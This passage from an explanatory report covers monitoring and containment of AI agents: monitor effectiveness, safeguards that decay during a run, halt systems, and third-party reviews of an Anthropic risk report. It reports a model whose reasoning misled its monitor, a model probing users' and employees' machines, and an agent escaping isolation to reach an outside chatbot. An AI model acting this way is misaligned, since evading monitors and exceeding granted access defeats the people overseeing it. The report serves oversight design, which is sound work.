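A figure for d from another system isn't enough. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it monitors. Situations that confuse the vehicle may also confuse its monitor. Anthropic's AI monitor failed in this way when Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it.

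OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what its developers or users wanted. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared, explored its user's live machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. The test shows that the safeguards work better on known problems, but a small set of past cases can't establish a d of 0.99 for future ones.

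### Safeguards that weaken during a run

Containment can decline even if the agent's hazard rate stays constant. A log may fill its disk and stop recording, or the alarm system's password may expire. The agent may also note a way around a restriction and use it again. If the servers keep backups for seven days, the operator can undo a mistake from day two on day five but not on day 20.

Suppose d is 0.99 for the first week, but then the monitor stops working and nobody notices. The guaranteed chance of avoiding harm over the three weeks drops from 98.5 to 36 percent. The operator should therefore plant faults in the third week of a pilot run, and set the agent to enter its safe state if the monitor stops responding.

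False alarms also limit the length of a run. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running work that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if nothing is wrong. In an unsupervised run, nobody is there to let it continue. If a monitor raises a false alarm once per 100 hours on average, the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of working for three weeks without a pause. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but probably also lower d.

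### OpenAI's safety cases and halt system

AI developers have begun to adopt some of these methods, mainly for their own training and testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run with a leading model. OpenAI hopes these documents will become full safety cases but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

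OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own conduct. Unlike the airliner rules, which extend how long an aircraft may be far from help, these stages expand what a model can reach and who can use it.

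OpenAI also built a central halt system called Control Room. It stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of OpenAI's most advanced models in research stops too. This follows the same principle as a spacecraft timer that starts a recovery when no command arrives.

For an unsupervised run, an automatic trigger matters more than a stop button, because part of the delay can come before anyone presses the button. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent making 47 tool calls an hour, as in Bottleneck Labs' first trial,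 would make over 100 more in that time. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a complete safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, several with sub-claims. Two of the main claims are that known misalignment is likely to do little harm and that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may have hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report, although it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

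Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

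An argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe may hold for one model and fail for the next. It also doesn't cover everything a server operator needs to rule out, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe may still be able to delete a customer's database.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR more access. Since October, six METR staff have been able to use its internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about the risks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

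METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more internal data and covered a different part of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) considers repeated assessments of a whole company more promising than a single check when a model is released, partly because companies use models internally as well as selling them.

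Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is concerned with losing control of AI, where even a forecast over several months is hard to justify. A claim about one agent on one set of servers is easier to check, provided the operator writes down before the run what would count as harm and who will look for it afterwards.
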